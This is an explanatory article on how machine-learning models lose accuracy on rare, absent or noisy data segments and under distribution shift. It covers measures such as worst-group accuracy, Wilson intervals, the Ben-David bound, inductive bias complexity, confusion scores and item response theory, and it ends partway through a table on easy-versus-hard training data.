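# How machine-learning models lose accuracy on unusual segments of data, and how to measure the loss

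## What a data segment is and how its performance gap is defined

A machine-learning model is a program that learns to make predictions from examples, such as past loans and their outcomes, or X-rays and the diagnoses doctors gave. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings until its answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Engineers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. Accuracy is an average over all those cases, so a model with high accuracy can still do badly on an identifiable group of them.

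A segment is a part of the data whose members share a feature, such as being patients of one hospital, applicants for one loan product or storms of one category. When the members are people, researchers usually call the segment a group. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers, has four groups. Non-blond women make up 44% of the photographs and blond men 1%, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024).

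### Why average-error training gives a rare segment little weight

Training needs a score for how wrong each answer is, which researchers call the loss. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the settings with the lowest average loss over the training examples. If segment k makes up a share α_k of the data, and R_k is the average loss on that segment, the method minimises

R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + α_K R_K

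A segment with 5% of the cases has a weight of 0.05 in this sum. Reducing the segment's error by one point therefore lowers the sum about as much as reducing the error on the other 95% by a twentieth of a point.

A rare segment's small weight does no harm when the same settings suit every segment, but it matters when segments need different answers. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem. Everyone in one segment has the value −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The model must predict a single number for everyone, and its loss is the squared distance from the true value. If the segments are the same size, the best answer is 0, which gives both the same loss. If 95% of people have the value −1 and 5% have +1, the best answer is −0.9, so the common segment has a loss of 0.01 and the rare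 one a loss of 3.61. If the loss is the plain distance instead, the best answer is exactly the larger segment's value, here −1, even when that segment is only slightly larger.

Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "representation disparity" for this pattern of low average loss and high loss for a small group. They also show how the disparity can reinforce itself. In one simulation, two groups started with equal size and accuracy, users left in proportion to the errors they encountered, and the model was retrained on those who remained. After 500 rounds, one group had nearly vanished from the data.

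*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) examines TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that makes predictions for a new row by weighting labelled rows. The simulated data had two common segments, each making up 45% of the data, and two rare ones of 5% each. TabPFN placed 97% of its weight on rows from the same segment for a typical common case, but only 23% for a typical rare case, so the rare case's prediction relied mostly on rows from other segments. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the four segments and was about 31% on the worst of them.

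### The generalisation gap

The training distribution, P, is the population from which the training examples come. The target distribution, Q, is the population on which somebody tests or uses the model. Cases from P are in-distribution, and cases from a population that differs from P are out-of-distribution. For a model f, with R standing for its expected error on a population, the generalisation gap is

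gap = R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula. For a single segment, the segment's error replaces R_Q.

Both terms refer to new cases, so the gap does not include the ordinary difference between training and test error. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the X-rays it trained on, 96% of new X-rays from the same hospital, and 88% of X-rays from a second hospital. The first drop, three points, occurs because the model has partly fitted chance patterns in its training sample. The second drop, eight points, is the generalisation gap. Standard learning theory deals with the first drop. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the second as a separate term for the change in distribution, and a bound on the first drop does not limit it.

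Terms vary between papers, which can mislead readers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 points. They call the part of a fall that comes from the change of population the "distribution gap", and use "generalization gap" only for the part that comes from random sampling in a finite test set.

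### Four kinds of shift

A target distribution can differ from the training distribution in several ways. In the table below, the label is the answer the model has to predict.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The relation between input and label | A house-price model learns mostly from flats and then values mostly detached houses. Buyers still pay the same for any given property. |
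| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs look like for each label | A flu model moves from summer to winter. More patients have flu, and flu has the same symptoms. |
| Conditional shift (Y\|X shift) | The relation between input and label | Possibly the mix of inputs | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. |
| Subpopulation shift | The share of each segment | Inputs and labels within each segment | A speech recogniser learns from recordings with few Scottish speakers and then serves a call centre in Glasgow. |

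The categories overlap. If the input reveals which segment a case belongs to, and the relation between input and label stays the same within each segment, a subpopulation shift is also a covariate shift. If the input does not reveal the segment, and the relation differs between segments, the same change in segment shares looks like a conditional shift, because cases with identical inputs now come from a different mix of segments and so have different outcomes on average. Zhao calls it a common mistake to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Calling the Glasgow case a pure change in shares, for example, requires assuming that Scottish callers there speak like the few in the training recordings.

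### Rare, absent and noisy segments

Poor accuracy on a segment can have three different causes. One is that the segment is rare in the training data, as blond men are in CelebA. A model can still learn from the few examples there are, so giving them more weight or collecting more of them can help.

Other segments are absent from the training data altogether, and Zhao gives a short proof that training data alone cannot guarantee accuracy on them. The proof compares two possible worlds. The correct yes-or-no labels are the same in both wherever there is training data, and opposite in the missing region. Because the training data are identical, the procedure produces the same model in both worlds. Each answer the model gives in the missing region is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world it is wrong on half the region or more. Good results on an absent segment therefore depend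 on an assumption about how the segment resembles the rest. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, reports results consistent with this. Methods designed to protect weak segments gave consistent gains against spurious correlations (patterns that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere) and against rare labels, but little or no gain when the test data had attributes missing from training.

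A noisy segment is one where the inputs do not settle the answer, or where the recorded answers are wrong. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias is the error from using a model too rigid, or otherwise unsuited, to match that predictor. Variance is the error that depends on which training examples the model happened to get. More examples reduce variance and a better-suited model reduces bias, but only new input variables reduce noise. If the best possible predictor is wrong on 25% of a segment, a model that is right on 70% of it can gain at most five percentage points. Chen and colleagues also prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can reach equal error on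 both unless it gets more information or does worse than it could on one of them. When there are many inputs, nobody can measure noise reliably without making further assumptions about the data.

Rare and noisy cases are easy to confuse because a model has low confidence on both. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) contrast an unusual photograph of a horse with one mislabelled "donkey". More pictures like the first would improve the model, but the second needs to be cleaned or removed. The researchers added both kinds of example to image datasets and trained a network in the ordinary way. By the end of training, its confidence scores could not separate the rare examples from the mislabelled ones. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), practitioners who confuse the two filter out valid rare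 cases as outliers or generate extra copies of corrupted ones.

### How the average moves when the model does not

Consider a model that is 96% accurate on a common segment and 70% accurate on a rare one. The common segment supplies 95% of cases, so the average is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 70% = 94.7%

Now the rare segment grows to 30% of cases. Nobody has touched the model, and it is exactly as good on each segment as before, yet the average becomes

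0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 70% = 88.2%

Average accuracy falls by 6.5 points. Kim and colleagues show that, for two segments, the change in average error equals the change in the rare segment's share multiplied by the difference between the two error rates (here 0.25 × 26 points). Even a large change in the mix has no effect if the segments have equal error rates, and a shift towards the easier segment raises average accuracy.

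The average can also improve while a segment gets worse. Suppose an update raises accuracy by one percentage point on the common segment and lowers it by ten on the rare one. At the original mix, the average rises from 94.7% to about 95.2%, and anyone who watches only the average will approve the update.

### Sampling error in small segments

The rare segment's 70% accuracy is hard to measure precisely because a random test set of 1,000 cases contains only about 50 rare ones. The usual estimate of chance variation in an accuracy p measured on n cases is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the margin is about 13 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. For the 950 common cases, the margin is little more than one point. Narrowing the rare segment's margin to three points would take about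 900 rare cases, or a random test set of roughly 18,000.

The formula fails on very small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that on a test of 20 questions, it can produce intervals that extend past 100% or have zero width. A model that gets all 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known for certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 84% to 100% in that case, and 56% to 81% for 35 right answers out of 50. It was one of the two best methods for right-or-wrong scores in the comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

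Crossing several features, such as sex, age and type of scanner, quickly produces many small segments. Analysts may then mistake a lack of evidence for a gap as evidence that there is none. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that with a very small group, a test can hardly ever reject the claim that a model is perfectly fair. Analysts may also mistake chance differences for real gaps. If they test 20 segments at the usual 5% level on a model with no real differences between them, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore applies a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows. The largest gap in a long list deserves particular caution. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to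 predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares two kinds of clinical model, the largest estimated gap was in a subgroup with substantial statistical uncertainty.

### Worst-group accuracy and AUC

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any listed segment. In the worked example, it stays at 70% when the mix changes. No mixture of the listed segments can push the average below it. On five real tabular benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that TabPFN averaged 73.75% accuracy when every group counted equally and 47.94% on the worst group.

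The choice of measure affects which model people use. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points lower, on average, than the best available stopping point. But worst-group accuracy covers only the segments that somebody thought to list, and it tends to come out too low when segments are small, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. Yang and colleagues also found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the share of a label's predictions that are correct, measured for the label where that share is lowest.

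Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If 2% of the patients in a segment have a disease, a model that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate there but misses every case. AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the always-"no" model gets 0.5. Because AUC does not depend on the proportion of positives, it allows a fairer comparison between a hospital where a disease is common and one where it is rare. But AUC measures only ranking, so if a model's scores are too high by the same amount for everyone in a segment, the AUC within that segment does not change, while a fixed cut-off produces many more false alarms. AUC estimates are also imprecise when either label is scarce, as in a segment of 50 patients with two positives.

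### What researchers disagree about

Researchers hold three views of what makes a segment difficult. Some attribute the difficulty to the task and the distance between datasets, while others attribute it to individual examples. A third group holds that a drop in accuracy means little until its causes are separated. Practitioners face a related choice between one pooled model trained on all segments and separate models, each trained only or mainly on one segment.

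## The view that difficulty lies in the task and the distance between datasets

A hospital that wants to use an X-ray model on a new group of patients would like to know how hard that group is before training begins. Accuracy scores are little help because they depend on the model as well as the data. If a network is right on 88% of the new patients, its errors on the other 12% may arise because those cases are hard or because the network is weak. Item response theory, which infers a question's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, also requires trained models. Some researchers have therefore looked for measures of difficulty that depend only on the task and the data.

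Such a measure would put any two segments on one scale and would stay valid as models improved. A theoretical argument for it starts from David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does well on every possible task. Training data alone never determine how to handle new cases, so part of every solution has to come from the model's design. The size of the part that the design must supply seems to be a property of the task.

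### Difficulty as missing information

The AI researcher François Chollet formalised this idea in his 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines generalisation difficulty as the share of a solution's information that the training material does not supply.

Here, the information in a string of symbols, written H, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, a definition from algorithmic information theory. A million alternating zeros and ones contain very little information, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost always contain about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input.

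In this notation, as Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, sets it out, Chollet's formula is

difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does the task well enough in use, and T is the shortest program that does best on the training material. If S is 1,000 bits long and someone who already has T needs 200 more bits to produce it, the difficulty is 0.2, whereas it is 1 if T doesn't help. For a pricing model trained on flats, the difficulty of pricing houses is near 0 if the same rule determines both prices, and higher if houses follow a different rule.

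Gurevich, a logician, shows that the ratio is unstable. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language shifts every length by at most a constant, but that constant matters in a ratio. Gurevich takes a task whose difficulty is 1/100 in one language and supposes that both lengths are a million bits greater in another. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which moves the task from the easy end of the scale to the hard end. Fixing one language would remove this problem, but a worse one is that no algorithm can compute H, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich thinks the theory can still serve as inspiration, which seems right, but a hospital cannot use it to calculate the difficulty for its patients.

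### Inductive bias complexity

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, replace program length with a proportion. Their measure is called inductive bias complexity, inductive bias being whatever in a model's design, apart from the data, favours some solutions over others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a very large space of hypotheses, each a possible rule from inputs to outputs, and treat them all as equally likely.
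2. Keep only the hypotheses that fit the training data.
3. Find the fraction of these whose error on the target distribution Q is no more than a chosen level ε.
4. Take minus the logarithm of that fraction.

As a formula,

I = −log₂ Pr( error on Q ≤ ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data )

If 1 in 1,024 of the fitting hypotheses also generalises, the complexity is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The model's design has to halve the set of fitting hypotheses ten times.

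In a toy case, ten inputs each have a yes-or-no label that the training data do not determine. All 1,024 ways to fill in the labels are consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely correct, a fraction of 1 in 1,024, so the complexity is 10 bits. If one mistake is allowed, 11 of the 1,024 are acceptable, and the complexity drops to about 6.5 bits. If instead the training data determine three of the labels, 128 possibilities remain, and the complexity of getting every label right is 7 bits.

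### Wasserstein distance and the upper bound

Nobody can count hypotheses like this for real photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. For example, half the homes in the training data might have 60 square metres and half 100, while in the target data half have 60 and half 140. Turning one heap into the other then means moving half the sand by 40 square metres and leaving the rest in place, so the distance is 20 square metres.

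The bound assumes that small changes to an input or to a hypothesis cause only small changes in the loss. Write θ* for the true rule, θ for a hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly, d for the distance between two hypotheses, W for the Wasserstein distance, and L for a constant that captures how sensitive the loss is. Then

error of θ on Q ≤ L × d(θ, θ*) × W(P, Q)

Every fitting hypothesis within a distance of ε/(L × W) from the true rule therefore has an error of at most ε. The fraction of fitting hypotheses inside that radius is a lower limit on the fraction that generalises, so its negative logarithm is an upper limit on the complexity. Doubling the distance between the datasets halves the radius. In a hypothesis space with D free dimensions, that divides the volume inside the radius by 2^D and adds D bits to this upper limit.

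D itself grows very quickly with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Photographs of one object on a turntable have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many pixels they contain. A grid with ten cells in each direction has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10¹⁴ in fourteen, and a hypothesis must assign an output to every cell. Complexity therefore grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension, but only polynomially with the fineness of detail in each direction.

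Boopathy and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at 14. Their estimates were 27 for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 48 for ImageNet. The resulting complexities were about 10¹⁶, 3 × 10³² and 10⁴¹ bits, and most engineers would rank the three datasets in the same order. The figure for Omniglot, where a model must recognise handwritten letters after one example of each, was less expected, at about 10¹⁴⁵ bits.

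The ranking is less relevant to unusual segments than one would expect from the formula. The bound allows for a shift between populations, but the image rankings contain none. The estimates treat the training set as a random sample from the target distribution, so W reflects only how thinly the sample covers that distribution. The rankings also concern ordinary test error rather than the generalisation gap.

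An appendix to the same paper reports a more damaging result. Boopathy and colleagues replaced all of ImageNet's labels with zeros, so every picture had the same right answer. They kept the hypothesis space the same, and the complexity stayed at 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits. A randomly chosen target function also gave this figure. This happens because the calculation treats all hypotheses as equally likely, which makes a simple rule as hard to single out as a complicated one. Real training methods favour simple rules, so the all-zero task would be trivial for them. The score depends on the inputs, the number of classes and the size of the training set, and hardly at all on how hard the labels are to predict.

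### Direct estimates

A second paper, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024), does not use the bound. It samples many hypotheses that fit the training data, for example by training a network repeatedly from random starting points. It then records each one's test error, fits a curve to the distribution of errors, and uses the curve to estimate the probability of an error below the target level. The curve is necessary because few or none of the sampled models have errors that low.

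They did this for the hypothesis spaces of a nine-layer neural network and a kernel method, which predicts from a new case's similarity to the training cases.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | 2023 upper-bound estimate (bits) | 2024 estimate, kernel (bits) | 2024 estimate, network (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | about 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | about 3 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
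| ImageNet | 48 | about 10⁴¹ | no estimate | no estimate |

The new figures are between 12 and 30 orders of magnitude lower, partly because the method is more precise and partly because the hypothesis spaces may be narrower. MNIST is still easier than CIFAR-10, but the size of the difference now depends on the kind of model. CIFAR-10 requires 4% more bits than MNIST in the kernel space and almost nine times as many in the network space. The more exact version therefore lacks the approach's main attraction, which was that its results did not depend on the kind of model.

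### The Ben-David bound

Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of moving a model from one population to another, have approached the same problem from the side of the datasets. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the field's standard result in papers of 2006 and 2010. It holds for every model h in a chosen class of models:

error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + discrepancy(P, Q) + λ

- The error on P is h's error on new cases from the training distribution.
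- The discrepancy reflects how well models in the class can tell the two distributions apart. In its usual form, it compares how often two models from the class disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q, and takes the largest difference that any pair produces. Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.
- λ is the lowest total, error on P plus error on Q, that any single model in the class can reach. It is large when no one rule suits both populations.

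To prove the bound, let f* be the model that reaches λ. Wherever h is wrong on Q, either f* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the discrepancy, and on P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h's error on P, f*'s errors on P and Q, and the discrepancy.

Suppose a model has a 4% error on the training distribution, the discrepancy is 10% and λ is 3%. Its error on the target is then at most 17%, so its generalisation gap is at most 13 percentage points. Subtracting the error on the training distribution from both sides of the bound shows that the gap of every model in the class is at most the discrepancy plus λ. Because this limit does not depend on h, it is probably the best mathematical statement of the view that difficulty lies between the datasets.

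The bound is often useless in practice. Aaronson, Lee and Li point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that the discrepancy can reach its maximum when two datasets differ only in something irrelevant. The bound then allows any error up to 100%, so it provides no information.

### Probability amplification

Aaronson and colleagues work with a different quantity, which Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined in 2012. It measures how much more common a rare event can become when the population changes:

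ρ(ε) = the smallest ratio P(E) / Q(E), over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε

The relevant event is that the model is wrong. If ρ is not too small, a mistake that is common in the target population cannot have been very rare in the training data.

If a rare segment grows from 5% of cases in training to 30% in use, with nothing else changed, events inside it become six times as common, so ρ is 1/6 for any ε up to 30%. A model that is wrong on 6% of target cases must then be wrong on at least 1% of training cases. Enough data to rule out an error of 1% or more in training therefore guarantees an error below 6% in use. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the number of examples this takes grows as 1/(ε × ρ), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the shift requires roughly six times as much data. If the target is the rare segment alone, ρ is 0.05 and the shift requires about twenty times as much.

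The calculation shows how a segment's rarity adds to its difficulty without any notion of distance between inputs. It assumes that one rule gives the correct labels in both populations, and that the model class contains that rule. A second theorem covers noisy labels. For a model with the lowest error on the training sample, and with r a value that ρ does not fall below, it gives

error on Q ≤ (opt + λ) / r + ε

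where opt is the lowest error that any model in the class can reach on P. With opt at 1%, λ at 3% and r at 1/6, the limit is 24% plus ε. Small imperfections in training become large permitted errors in use.

Both theorems fail when the target contains cases that training could never produce, because ρ can then be zero and no amount of data gives a guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues say this limitation rules out most of the situations people care about. The limitation agrees with Zhao's proof that training data alone cannot guarantee accuracy on a segment missing from that data.

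They avoid the problem by requiring less overlap. If the true rule and the learned model each depend on at most k of the n input features, the two populations need to resemble each other only on those features, and the rest can differ by any amount. Searching for the features that matter adds only a term proportional to k × log n to the amount of data needed. However, the guarantee now depends on which features the learned model uses, as well as on the task and the datasets.

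### Distances that miss the label

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of two datasets that are far apart in a way that should not matter. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and by chance the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. In the new photographs it is yellow. No one seriously expects a practical system to fail on them. Yet two rules fit the training data equally well: "cat or dog", and "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if the pixel is yellow". These rules give opposite answers on every new photograph.

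The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Two clinics have identical X-rays, but one labels healthy patients 0 and sick patients 1, and the other does the opposite. A model that is 96% accurate at the first clinic is 4% accurate at the second, even though the distance between the two sets of images is zero.

| Measure | One irrelevant pixel changes in every photograph | Identical images, labels swapped |
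|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between inputs | Tiny | 0 |
| Discrepancy, if the class contains both pixel rules | 1, the maximum | 0 |
| ρ, computed on inputs | 0, so no guarantee | 1, the best possible value |
| λ, if the class contains the correct rule for the training data | 0 | 1 |
| What an ordinary model's accuracy would do | Barely change | Reverse |

Only λ matches the last row in both columns, but estimating it requires labels from the target population, and anyone who has those labels can measure the model's error directly. The Wasserstein distance gives a good result in the pixel example only because one pixel is a small part of an image. Putting a new background behind every animal would produce a much larger distance without changing any correct label.

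The same looseness appears in real data. Aaronson and colleagues used 2024 US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, on data from California and tested it on data from Texas. The data had 711 input columns, more than half of them from outside the standard list for predicting income, and a penalty controlled how many columns received any weight. Accuracy below means the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

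| Columns in use | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy in Texas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 points |
| about 700 | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 points |

The two states' data were the same in both rows, so the distance between them was too. Yet the gap was about fourteen times larger in the second row, and nothing in the Californian results indicated it. With more columns, the models began to use some whose values differed more between the states. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers prepared the data, since categories found only in California became columns of zeros in Texas, and the researchers present the result as an association. Still, it fairly illustrates that a bound on distance limits how badly the worst model in a class can do, while a bank or hospital uses one particular model, which may do far better.

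### A benchmark of generalisation measures under controlled shift

A number computed from the trained model, before any test on the target, might predict the loss of accuracy better than a distance between datasets does. Researchers have proposed dozens of these generalisation measures and have mostly checked them on in-distribution data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, checked them on damaged images. Their benchmark tests whether a single figure obtained in advance can replace a test on the target. This is also a hope behind distances between datasets, which the benchmark does not test.

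They trained many versions of three convolutional image networks on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They computed each measure from CIFAR-10's training data, then tested the networks on two altered versions of the test images, one with corruptions and one with sequences of small perturbations, both with the same objects to recognise.

A measure's success on clean images was a poor guide to its success on altered ones. Sharpness measures, which record how much the loss rises when the model's internal values change slightly, carried over fairly well. Some others were weak on clean images but informative on altered ones, though not for every network. Calibration measures compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. On corrupted images, their average rank correlation with the gap was 0.36 for one network and below 0.1 for the other two. Results also depended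 on which training setting varied. For one network that the researchers examined closely, many measures did little better than chance at ranking versions that differed only in learning rate, but did better when the versions differed in weight decay, a penalty on large internal values.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one model from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice from 0 (the model with the smallest gap in the set) to 1 (the model with the largest).

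| Basis for choosing | Average score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Random choice | 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.57 |

The best measure clearly beat a random choice, but its interval overlaps with that of plain validation accuracy, which takes almost no computation. The scores cover only models that had fitted their training data closely, and the researchers did not fix the cut-off in advance. They defined the gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, so a model that is poor on both can have a small gap. When they replaced training accuracy with accuracy on clean test images, which gives the generalisation gap proper, the correlations were generally weaker. They did not compare any method that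 predicts accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled target data, and the results may not carry over to natural shifts or to other kinds of network. Within each of the 26 sets, every model was of the same basic type and faced the same task and the same shift. The differences in gap therefore came from the models themselves, through how each was trained and, for one of the three types, also through its depth and width.

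## The view that difficulty lies in individual examples

A distance between datasets gives a whole segment one number, but the examples within a segment vary in difficulty. Even an unfamiliar hospital sends many X-rays that almost any model would read correctly, and a familiar hospital sends some that most models misread. Some researchers therefore assign a difficulty to each example and treat a dataset as a mixture of easy and hard examples.

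On this view, a change in the mix of easy and hard examples can lower average accuracy, just as the growth of a rare segment can. If hospital B sends a larger share of hard X-rays than hospital A, a model will be less accurate at B even if it reads each kind of X-ray equally well at both hospitals. If this happens in practice, hard X-rays from any hospital should help a developer improve the model for B. The view would also explain why very different models tend to lose accuracy on the same new test set, since the set would contain more hard examples. Researchers can test the view by checking whether a model is equally accurate on equally difficult examples from different datasets.

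### Confusion scores

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tested the idea on photographs. They trained a set of ResNets, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random settings. They then gave every test photograph a confusion score, which measures how undecided the networks are as a group:

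1. Each network assigns a probability to each of the ten classes. Average these probabilities across the networks.
2. Compute the entropy of the averages, s = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the average probability of class j.
3. Do this after every pass through the training data, and average the results.

The entropy is 0 if every network is certain of the same class, and ln 10, about 2.3, if the average probability is equal across all ten. An average of 97% "plane" and 3% "ship" gives 0.13, and an even split between "cat" and "dog" gives 0.69. Step 3 is included because a difficult photograph's entropy varies widely from one pass to the next. Step 3 also gives lower scores to photographs on which the networks settle early. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method works on unlabelled photographs.

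Şimşek and colleagues scored CIFAR-10's own test set and three other collections with the same ten classes.

| Test set | Mean confusion score | Average accuracy after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

All three shifted sets contained more high-confusion photographs than the original test set. Error rates on low-confusion photographs were close to those on the original test set, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the high-confusion ones.

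The researchers then used the mixture idea to predict accuracy. They divided the scores into 40 bands, measured a model's accuracy in each band on the original test set, and reweighted the bands to match their shares in the new set. This needs no labels from the new set. Across hundreds of networks of several types, the predictions reproduced the trend in the true accuracies. They were best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels. Entropies from very early in training made the predictions too low, and those from late in training made them too high. Entropies from the fifth pass worked best, but finding that out required labels from the new set.

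### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing and places the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Take a strong model with ability 2 and a weak one with ability 0:

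| | Easy question (β = −1) | Hard question (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% |
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% |

The strong model is as likely to answer the hard question correctly as the weak model is to answer the easy one, because in both cases ability exceeds difficulty by 1.

In practice, only the right and wrong answers are known, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit them. If every model answers every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models failed each one. The formula also gives a stronger model a better chance on every question, so it cannot represent questions on which stronger models do worse.

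More elaborate versions add parameters for lucky guesses or for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried several in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, but went back to the Rasch model after the most elaborate version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

### Training on one level of difficulty and testing on the others

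Kordi and colleagues studied whether training a language model on easy questions makes it better at hard ones, and vice versa. They used six datasets, each with answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models recorded on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site of test results. The questions covered school science, school and competition mathematics, expert knowledge, reasoning puzzles and long stories such as murder mysteries. For each dataset, they estimated every question's difficulty and sorted the questions into ten equal bands.

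They then fine-tuned, or further trained, seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (internal settings) on one band at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bands and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance in both directions, sometimes until the fine-tuned model was worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, the expert-knowledge dataset, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest band did well on the next few bands, but its results then worsened quickly and were poor from the sixth band up. On the reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest bands made the same model worse at easy questions. On ARC, the school-science dataset, training on one band rarely improved results on another. GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset, was a partial exception. Qwen models made moderate gains across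 bands, but for most bands Llama models did not.

The MMLU-Pro result deserves the most weight because each of its bands has about 1,200 questions, which keeps the margin of sampling error on each accuracy score below three points. The story dataset has only about 76 questions per band, so its margin can reach 11 points. Bands that small are also poor training sets. The main results exclude two other datasets because models learned nothing measurable from bands of fewer than 55 questions.

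Fine-tuning can itself lower accuracy. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with the competition mathematics problems, every model got significantly worse, so they used correct solutions written by language models instead. If a model scores lower after fine-tuning, the style of the training material may therefore be part of the reason.

### The case for easy training data

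A year earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters. They put eight or ten solved examples in front of each test question and left the model's parameters alone. The test questions were always hard, while the examples were easy, hard or absent. Their measure compares the resulting accuracies:

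supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

| Dataset | How the researchers rated difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Expert rating from 1 to 3 | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Type of thinking required | 100% | ±20 points |
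| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Number of reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
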